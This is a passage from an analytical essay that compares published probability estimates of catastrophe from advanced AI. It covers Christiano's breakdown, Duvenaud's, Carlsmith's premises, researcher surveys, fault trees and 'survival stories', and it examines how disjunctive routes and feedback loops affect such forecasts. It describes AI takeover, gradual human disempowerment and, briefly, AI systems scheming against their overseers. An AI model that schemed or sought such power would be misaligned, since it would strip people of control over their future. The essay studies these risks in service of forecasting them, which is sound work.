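Christiano divided his total by the kind of catastrophe. In 2023 he put the probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post that turns his numbers into diagrams, reproduces the list behind this total:

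- 22% for AI takeover, made up of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later
- 9% for most humans dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism
- 15% for messing up in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, for example by "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments

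Christiano's list has no separate entry for gradual disempowerment. A dystopia that nobody intended would belong in the 15%. But Christiano expected his 2019 story about measurable goals to end with AI systems taking physical control, which would put it at least partly in the 22%. If competition between states ended in a war that killed most people, it would go in the 9%. Readers can't work out his probability for competitive or gradual catastrophe from the list, because he sorted futures by how they end and the same pressure can lead to several endings.

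One of the diagrams shows probability flowing from each outcome to the next, but the post's author cautions that the specific flows are probably guesses. Christiano recommended treating his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another. He said only the 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build was really related to his day job. He described himself as someone who had thought a bit in passing about the rest, including everything that doesn't involve a takeover.

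### What counts as doom

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors on the gradual disempowerment paper, has given a probability for a broader, less definite outcome than extinction. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant a world in which he could see that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people aren't literally dead. For example, people might have been forced to become poor digital copies of themselves that nobody ever runs.

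Wiblin asked Duvenaud to split the probability between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave a single total of 70–80%. Earlier in the interview, he had said that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment progresses partway before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. To split his total, he would need a rule for such mixed cases, like the one Critch used.

Duvenaud gives such a high number mainly because of competition. He thinks every kind of animal has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die, and that humans are by default in the same position. This is a reason to worry about the long run, but it is an imprecise guide to the chance of doom by 2100, because other animals couldn't foresee the competition or agree to limit it, and most evolutionary change takes far longer than a century.

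Wiblin then asked how much lower the figure would be if Duvenaud thought that a dynamic future full of competing intelligent beings was good. Duvenaud said it would drop to 5% or 10%. The remaining risk is that a single stable power takes charge and gets its values mostly wrong. So 60 to 75 percentage points of his estimate depend on a judgement about which futures are good. Two people could agree completely about what will happen and still give estimates of 75% and 7%. Carlsmith keeps this sort of judgement separate from his forecasts by putting it in his sixth premise.

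Group estimates have the same problem. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, but respondents were in effect answering several different questions. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no humans like today's around. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

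### If a few people stay in power

AI could also take influence away from nearly everyone and leave a small group of owners and officials in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, treats this as a separate risk called power concentration. He also considers scenarios in which all humans lose power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment. He guesses that these are ten times less likely than "extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe".

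Davidson's factor of ten is a ratio, so it gives a probability only when combined with an estimate for the other risks. It is also unclear whether Davidson is comparing all-human disempowerment with each of the other two risks or with both together. If power concentration has a probability of 10% and misalignment 20%, and the two are mutually exclusive, the probability of all-human disempowerment would be 1%, 2% or 3%, depending on the interpretation. Davidson labelled the post "very rough" and wrote it after a couple of days with the paper, so the factor of ten is best read as "much less likely".

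One commenter in an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues drew the boundary very differently, giving a probability of "40%-ish", without a date, to something in the ballpark of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. For comparison, the commenter gave 20% to scheming, in which AI systems secretly work against the people in charge of them, and put a direct takeover at about 10% once developers take precautions.

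This commenter's 40% includes power concentration, which Davidson compares with gradual disempowerment rather than counting as part of it. That difference could explain why the commenter appears to think gradual disempowerment is more likely than takeover, while Davidson appears to think it is far less likely. Someone who gives extreme power concentration a 36% probability and the disempowerment of everyone 4% could roughly agree with both. The 40% may also include outcomes that are not existential catastrophes, since countries have lost democracy before and later regained it.

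### One writer, two methods

Perhaps people who judge gradual catastrophe as a whole simply don't like multiplying. At least one writer used both methods in the same piece, a critical review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The reviewer estimates the probability of this kind of misaligned takeover from five steps, each conditional on the ones before:

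| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to prevent catastrophic misalignment | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods also fail | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after near misses | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

These multiply to 2.6%. The reviewer then gives a probability of about 8% that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. The reviewer does not break this second estimate, which is about three times as large, into steps.

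The contrast fits the general pattern, but there are ordinary explanations for it. The book is about misaligned AI, so a reviewer has good reason to examine that risk more closely. The phrase "used to cause" also sounds more like deliberate misuse than slow loss of influence, so it is unclear how much of the 8% is gradual disempowerment.

### Surveys of researchers

A survey that asked about sudden and gradual loss of control separately would avoid some of these difficulties. The closest is an old one. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They told respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios, with a sixth option for anything else:

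- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause humans to die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. This is the first half of Christiano's 2019 post.
- A war that would not have been catastrophic without AI destroys humanity's prospects.
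- Someone intentionally misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. These medians add up to at most 82.5% because, as with the superforecasters, medians across several people need not add up to 100%. The means, which do add up, were 16% for the single hostile system, 16% for the influence-seeking systems, 18% for the easily measured goals, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for other scenarios.

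On average, these researchers thought that if AI caused an existential catastrophe, the gradual story was about as likely to be the cause as either kind of takeover. To get the probability that the gradual story comes true, the 18% has to be multiplied by the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at all. If that chance were 10%, the result would be 1.8%.

The averages are also close to an even split, which would give each of six options about 17%, but they seem to come from people with quite different and weakly held views. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

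Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios may not have been mutually exclusive. The gradual scenario was worded more mildly than the others, since it required only a permanent loss of "some" influence. That could have made it look more probable, although respondents were supposed to assume that an existential catastrophe had happened. Competition could contribute to any of the five scenarios, including the war scenario.

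Later surveys have often combined these outcomes in a single question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 respondents, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the question for their audience, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they attribute the gap partly to a self-selected audience and differences in wording. In both surveys, someone who expects a robot army could give the same answer as someone who expects humans to become irrelevant gradually.

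*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats loss of human agency, competitive dynamics, risks from many interacting AI systems, and AI pursuing its own goals as separate topics. A breakdown of the experts lists 127 under loss of human agency and 125 under AI pursuing its own goals, but these counts don't measure how probable either outcome is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another expert survey, reports a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

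Forecasters have also begun to estimate outcomes that resemble parts of the gradual story. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, and whether democracy would weaken in the ten largest economies. The first question excludes any loss of human influence that doesn't kill that many people. The second is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but democracies can weaken for many reasons unrelated to AI, and they can recover.

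### Writers who give no number

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to tackle global problems, describes gradual disempowerment as potentially very important in its profile of the problem, but gives no probability. Its staff are "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are, and find them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. The second difficulty is similar to Duvenaud's, since a future run by AI systems might be good if those systems have lives worth caring about, and a terrible waste if they have no experiences.

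Sceptics can be just as reluctant to use numbers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance, and concludes, without giving a figure, that their probability "appears limited". More specifically, he claims that these scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as their writers suggest. But an outcome can be fairly likely even if one particular path to it is very unlikely, so we can't infer much from his conclusion about the outcome's total probability.

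### The estimates compared

These numbers are probabilities of different things, so their average would not be meaningful. Some are conditional on a catastrophe and others are not, and several include takeover or power concentration as well as gradual loss of influence. Only the reviewer's 2.6% in the table, which is for misaligned takeover, comes from multiplying probabilities for a list of premises.

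| Who and when | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Inner structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | 35% | Extinction after losing control of early AGI | 80% of it sealed before 2030 | Single judgement, split by date |
| Critch, 2024 | A further 50% | Extinction after gradually ceding control | 80% of it from control ceded in 2030–2040 | Single judgement, split by date |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity's future irreversibly messed up | Within ten years of powerful AI | Sum of 22% (takeover), 9% (other mass death) and 15% (other ways) |
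| Duvenaud, 2025 | 70–80% | Almost everything he values destroyed | By 2100 | Single judgement covering sudden and gradual routes |
| Davidson, 2025 | Ten times less likely than power concentration or misalignment catastrophe | All humans disempowered with alignment solved | None given | Ratio |
| Commenter on the Kulveit paper | About 40% | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or loss of democracy | None given | Single judgement |
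| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None given | Product of five steps |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | About 8% | AI used to cause extinction or disempowerment in other ways | "Near future" | Single judgement |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 survey | 18% (mean) | Permanent loss of some influence to AI with easily measured goals | None given | Share of the risk, supposing AI has caused an existential catastrophe |
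| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | Single judgement covering all routes |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Single judgement covering all routes |

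## What happens when many routes lead to the same outcome?

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability of one route to catastrophe, while Christiano's 46% is a sum over several kinds. An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises on a list gives the whole probability of a conjunctive outcome, but for a disjunctive outcome it gives only the probability of the listed route.

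Kaj Sotala, who researches long-term risks from AI, argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that any one of several pathways could lead to catastrophe by itself, so people would have to deal with all of them. Sotala was replying to critics who had complained that the case for the risk relies on a chain of events, such as an AI system escaping its makers and then becoming powerful enough to take over before anyone notices. Another post in the series described four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one of them, AI makes up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to hand control over to it. The four can also happen together, since an AI system that had gained power gradually might then find a way to become much more powerful.

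### What a single list leaves out

Call the catastrophe C, and let A stand for the event that every premise leading up to it is true. Every possible future belongs either to A or to "not A", so the total probability has two parts:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A)

A stepwise estimate calculates the probability of reaching catastrophe through the listed steps and omits the probability of reaching it by other routes. The omitted probability can't be negative, so the estimate is a lower bound on the total if the probabilities assigned to the steps are right. If those probabilities are too high, the estimate may be too high as well.

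Carlsmith gave a 5.4% chance that his first five premises are all true, and his total of 5.1% counts only catastrophes in those futures. It leaves out catastrophes in the other 94.6% of futures. A 1% chance of catastrophe in those remaining futures would add about one percentage point to the total, and a 10% chance would add 9.5 points, nearly twice Carlsmith's original total.

### How much the routes overlap

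To include the other routes, a forecaster needs to know how often they would occur together. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. If all five happen in exactly the same futures, the total chance of catastrophe is 5%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If no two can happen together, it is 25%. The gap is wider for likelier routes. Five routes of 30% each give 30% if they fully overlap and about 83% if they are independent. They can't all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities would add up to 150%.

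The routes may overlap, since a government too weak to stop firms from handing over their decisions to AI may also be too weak to stop the release of a dangerous system. But closing one route can open another. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this point in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay that sorts bad outcomes into families such as misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. For instance, restricting access to advanced AI might prevent some misuse, but it could also concentrate power among the few people who still have access.

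If each of five routes may or may not occur, there are 32 possible combinations, and few people could estimate the probability of every one. It is easier to put the routes in order and estimate how likely each one is to cause the catastrophe if the earlier ones haven't. Critch does this by counting the slower route only in futures without an early extinction.

A complete list of the routes that could each cause catastrophe alone could still miss a catastrophe with many partial causes. Barak uses "hot mess" as a catch-all for futures in which a combination of factors leads somewhere very bad and nobody can point to a single cause. He guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will happen this way. Suppose five harmful trends each have an independent 30% chance of becoming severe, and catastrophe follows only if at least three do. The chance of catastrophe is then about 16%, but a forecaster who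 checked whether each trend could destroy humanity by itself would find that none could.

A single route can also contain alternatives. In his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala considers several ways for AI to become dangerously capable, several ways for it to gain autonomy and several points at which it might turn against humanity. Suppose a route has five steps, each with a 60% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of completing the route is about 8%. But if a substitute achieves the same result in half of the cases where a step fails, the chance of getting past each step rises to 80%, and the chance of completing the route rises to about 33%. A forecaster who judged all five steps correctly but forgot the substitutes would underestimate the risk from this route by a factor of about four.

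### When rivals fill the gap

Critch's stories about the production web rely on this kind of substitution. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he argues that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough to stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. In his restaurant example, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than one member. Governments can replace each other too. In one version of the story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

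If a rival will fill every gap, no step by any particular actor is necessary, and learning that one actor failed to take it tells us little. The effect depends on the number of rivals. Suppose the process continues if at least one firm takes a dangerous step, and each firm independently has a 40% chance of taking it:

| Firms able to take the step | Chance that at least one does | Chance after learning that one firm refused |
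|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.0% |

One firm's refusal to replace its managers with AI would settle the matter if it were the only firm, but it makes almost no difference when there are ten. A premise like "this company replaces its managers with AI by 2035" is therefore of little use for estimating the risk that Critch describes. Forecasters can still put a probability on what companies do as a group, using a premise like "most large companies have replaced their managers with AI by 2035", because it can come true whichever companies do it. Carlsmith already words his premises this way, without naming a developer or a country.

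The table also assumes that the firms decide independently. If an enforceable agreement binds all ten, they will either all take the step or all refuse, and the chance that they take it is 40% however many firms there are. Learning that one firm refused would then reduce that chance to zero. So what we can infer from a refusal depends on the reason for it. If a regulator has forbidden the step, other firms will probably refuse too, but a firm that refuses because of its managers' scruples may lose business to a rival.

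Substitution can also fail when there are few suppliers. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that large AI models are trained on special chips that are scarce and extremely difficult to make, and that there are promising proposals for monitoring and restricting how buyers use them. If the only company able to make a chip stops selling it, customers can't switch to another supplier as easily as they could if a software company stopped selling an AI manager. Pressure on a few suppliers could therefore slow every company that depends on them.

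Cappelen and colleagues are less hopeful about agreements. They describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, because a ban would need the whole world's consent and each country and company would still want the benefits of better AI. They mention precedents, including international agreements against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning, but they are looking for a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years. An agreement that held for a few decades could still make a large difference to a forecast for 2070.

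Critch acknowledges that companies have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on standards, and that competition probably works differently in each industry. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, suggested in a comment posted as tkgilbert that people look at the structure of the market, including whether it has monopolies, unions, or regulators that companies might capture. A forecaster can check these facts, and would need to do so for each industry to establish how robust the process is there.

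### The multiple-stage fallacy

Sotala's and Critch's arguments suggest one reason why people who multiply the probabilities of premises tend to get low totals, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that there are others. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance on prediction markets was 74%.

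Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People fail to condition properly on the earlier stages, because it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned if those stages had come true. Trump winning the early contests, for example, would mean he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. People also overlook alternative routes, although Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. If an event with a 90% chance is split into ten steps, the steps must average about 99% each. Someone who thinks it overconfident to go above 95% for any step will arrive at about 60% at most.

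Yudkowsky advised people never to reason in this way. Several readers thought that went too far. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time and had excellent records. The errors are real, but a forecaster can multiply the stages' probabilities without making any of the three, and the first and third can occur even when the alternatives are listed correctly.

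Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% fell between the result of multiplying six steps at 50% (about 1.6%) and that of multiplying three (12.5%). He worried that the 5% mostly reflected the number of steps and a wish to look reasonably uncertain about each. His own probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six premises, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

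Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a case for survival, in which humanity escapes if any one of the premises is false. Soares replied that this didn't help, because six ways to escape, each at 50%, give a 63 in 64 chance of survival, which is equivalent to the original 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe. He thought that survival was the conjunctive outcome, because it might require several things at once: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimate.

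Carlsmith answered that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning that all their premises must hold. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is appropriate. An argument should be split into the parts it really has. If one factor, such as how competently governments respond, drives several premises, that factor should become a premise itself. He considered three premises close to the minimum for his own argument, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. In another exchange, he warned that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things it requires.

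He also doubted that humanity needs all three things on Soares's list. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem is easy. Here the dropped term is a chance of survival. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving in the futures where at least one condition fails, that would add about 23 percentage points to Soares's 22.5%. Carlsmith did not think that routes outside his own premises carried more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. That is a substantial concession, because if they carried half, the true figure would be double his product.

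Soares, posting as So8res (2022), later gave a much longer list of things that have to go right in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%. This time he himself raised the objection that multiplying many low chances of success is the same fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the items are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the individual chances.

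An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose institutions have a 10% chance of being highly competent. If they are, they meet each of ten requirements with a probability of 97%, and otherwise with a probability of 20%. Each requirement then has about a 28% chance of being met overall, and multiplying ten of those chances together gives roughly three in a million. The correct probability of meeting all ten is about 7%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Adding more obstacles to the list lowers the probability very little if one hidden factor decides whether people can overcome them.

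Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report raised a problem closer to Critch's. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular set of AI systems will disempower humanity. But to be safe, the world has to reach a state in which no developer will deploy such systems, and that may be much harder. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The reviewer thought very high probabilities might be correct for some premises, even though they feel overconfident, and arrived at 30% for all six premises together. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have said more about reaching a safe state. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other issues, including misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

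The reviewer who reached 2.6% for misaligned takeover, a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, defended multiplying, arguing that his estimate for each stage took the failure of the earlier ones into account and that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the direction of the error depends on how the writer divides up the problem. Anyone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, assuming it survived the years before, implies a 63% chance of doom. Harms also objected that the five stages leave out the possibility that humans are gradually disempowered, outcompeted or "driven to sacrifice our humanity to keep up".

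Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which conditions are necessary. Each condition can be tested by asking what would happen without it. This test is harder for writers on competition than for Carlsmith, whose last three premises describe damage, disempowerment and the loss of humanity's future, which almost any story of AI takeover has to include. Most of the events in Critch's stories are, by his own account, unnecessary for catastrophe. But having many routes doesn't by itself make catastrophe likely. Six independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 98% chance of catastrophe, while six with a 1% chance each give about 6%, so someone who calls a risk disjunctive still has to show that the routes are plausible.

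### A fault tree for superintelligence

Fault trees, which Critch and Russell used to classify harms, can show requirements and alternatives in the same diagram. An AND gate means that all of the causes must occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two independent causes each have a probability of 50%, the outcome has a probability of 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

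*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) draws such a tree for an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds humans in every respect. The catastrophe requires six conditions. The system gains a decisive advantage only if superintelligence is possible, someone builds a system able to start improving itself, and containment fails. It then causes a catastrophe only if people fail to make its goals safe, it doesn't make them safe on its own, and nothing deters it.

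The alternatives appear lower in the tree. For example, people could build the first self-improving system with a new design or by copying a human brain into a computer. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. The branch for failing to make the system's goals safe has 30 end points, because Barrett and Baum consider three approaches to safety, five kinds of failure for each, and failures either before or during self-improvement.

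Many levels of the tree also have a branch labelled "other". These branches allow for unlisted routes, but anyone who wanted a total would have to put a probability on causes nobody has thought of. Where Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one failure would be enough or several had to coincide, they drew gates marked "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each reading. With the two 50% causes above and equal weight on both readings, the result would be 50%. They put no numbers on their own tree because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research.

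Competition has a small place in this tree. A rival team might interfere with a system's goals, or a race might push developers to launch before their safety work is finished. But the event at the top is a superintelligence gaining control and using it to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself catastrophic, so a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost their influence doesn't count. A tree for gradual disempowerment could use the same gates, but it would need a different event at the top and mostly different branches.

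### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from the opposite end and list the ways that humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity, because its goals prevent it from doing so.
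- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these safeguards is enough to prevent destruction, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chain rule gives the probability of destruction, as it does for a list of premises, but each factor now covers every way a safeguard could fail. For example, a forecaster has to estimate only how likely it is that some firm or country would break a ban, not which one would.

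Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
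| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories" argues that each story faces serious difficulties, so it rejects the strong optimist's numbers and concludes that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still has to give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, or the risk exceeds 5%. The paper's 5% covers a few thousand years, so it is not directly comparable to Carlsmith's estimate, which stops at 2070.

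Listing ways to survive instead of routes to catastrophe also reverses the effect of leaving something out. If Carlsmith missed a route to catastrophe, his total is too low, but if Cappelen and colleagues missed a way to survive, their totals are too high. They acknowledge this and suggest adding a category for other survival stories. Their method is still affected by people's tendency to choose middling probabilities. The moderate optimist's 6.25% comes from multiplying four factors of 50%. If the same person treated alignment and oversight as one safeguard and also assigned it 50%, the result would double to 12.5%.

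Survival stories come closer than the fault tree to covering competitive and gradual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a ban would hold, mainly because of competition. They also consider a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a human, run large parts of the economy and the military and end up in conflict with people. They count it as destruction if humans survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

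But they exclude what they call mere loss of control, in which AI holds political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Kulveit and colleagues would count much of that as disempowerment. The alignment story has a similar gap. It covers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry about obedient ones. A forecaster could lower the probability of the alignment story to allow for this, but would have to look elsewhere for reasons to choose a particular number.

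## What happens when causes and effects reinforce each other?

Kulveit and colleagues worry even about obedient AI, partly because of positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder. Similarly, if losing influence over the economy makes people less able to defend their influence over the government, and vice versa, a modest early loss could grow into a permanent one.

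### How the economy, culture and the state affect each other

Each of these three systems influences the other two, and Kulveit and colleagues go through all six influences in turn. For example, companies lobby governments and pay for much of the news and entertainment people see. Governments tax and regulate companies, and they run schools. Culture affects what people buy and which laws they will tolerate.

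People often use one system to correct another. Workers whose employers won't make factories safer can vote for a government that will require it. This kind of help may weaken just as people need it more. If AI pushed down wages, the state would have to do more to support people, by taxing the companies that own AI and paying benefits. But the state would also get most of its revenue from those companies, and people with shrinking incomes would have less to spend on campaigns or independent newspapers. The companies could use their wealth to win favourable laws and make dependence on AI seem normal, and those laws and attitudes would then protect their wealth.

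Ministries, newspapers and factories also have much the same incentive to use AI, because each will want a system that does a job better and more cheaply than people. People may therefore end up with too little control over government, the media or the economy to use any one of them to repair the others.

But the links can spread corrections as well as damage. A government that still answers to voters can break up a company or fund public broadcasting. Whether the links make things better or worse depends on how strong each one is, and nobody has measured that for a society run largely by AI.

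Feedback also occurs outside gradual scenarios. *Disempowerment spirals* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, so the city becomes less able to respond, and the criminals gain more power. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most existential risks would work like this, including misaligned takeover, though they admit that they lack "a tight argument". An AI system that uses its resources to gain more resources is in a positive feedback loop. Carlsmith could still make a stepwise estimate because his premises keep the loop inside a single step. His fifth premise is that the damage goes on to disempower nearly everyone by 2070, and a forecaster can estimate the probability of that without saying how many times the loop repeats.

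### Putting a loop in order

Consider two premises about a gradual scenario: "the economy has drifted away from human interests by 2070" and "the state has drifted away from human interests by 2070". Call them E and S. The chain rule works in either order:

P(E and S) = P(E) × P(S given E) = P(S) × P(E given S)

This holds even if each drift helps cause the other, but the conditional probability is then hard to judge. In some of the futures where E is true, the economy drifted first and caused the state to drift. In others, the state stopped protecting workers and the economy drifted as a result, or each pushed the other several times. To estimate P(S given E), a forecaster has to consider all of these futures together. A forecaster who considers only what a drifting economy does to a state leaves out the futures where the state drifted first, and so estimates a different quantity.

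Assigning a date to each variable turns the loop into a chain with a single causal order. The economy in 2035 can affect the government in 2040, which can affect the economy in 2045, but nothing in 2045 can affect 2035. However, the chain is long and needs many more probability estimates.

Suppose that at any date each of the three systems is either aligned with people or not. Society is then in one of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states, and by the next date it could stay in that state or move to any of the other seven. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each of those seven moves, and the probability of staying is whatever remains. That makes 8 × 7 = 56 probabilities for one period, compared with six for Carlsmith's whole estimate. If the probabilities change as AI improves, the forecaster needs a new set of 56 for every period, or about 500 for a forecast to 2070 in five-year periods.

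The comparison is a little unfair, since the 56 numbers cover every path that society could take and Carlsmith's six cover only one. Forecasters could also get by with 12 numbers, four for each system, if they assumed that a misaligned system never recovers and that each aligned system has its own separate chance of becoming misaligned, which depends only on the current state of the other two. But whether misaligned systems can recover is one of the main disputes about gradual disempowerment, and forecasters who simplify this way would be assuming the answer.

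An invented example shows how much the links between systems can matter. Suppose each of three systems has a 5% chance per decade of becoming misaligned while the other two are aligned, a 15% chance when one of the others is misaligned, and a 40% chance when both are. After five decades, the chance that all three are misaligned is about 12%. If each system's chance stayed at 5% regardless of the others, it would be about 1.2%. A forecaster who knew exactly how likely each system was to fail by itself could therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance that all three fail.

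Alignment also comes in degrees. If each system had ten levels instead of two, there would be 1,000 joint states and 999,000 free probabilities per period. That is too many to fill in by hand, so people who want numbers usually describe the loop with an equation.

### Loop gain

The simplest equation needs only one number, the loop gain, which is how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop. What follows is an illustration and not a model of any real society. Suppose people lose one unit of influence, and the consequences cost them another g units. Losing those g units costs them a further g × g, and so on. The total loss is

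1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g), if g is below 1

| Loop gain | Total loss from an initial loss of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

People can't lose more influence than they have, so a gain of 1 or more means the loss continues until they have none left or something changes the gain.

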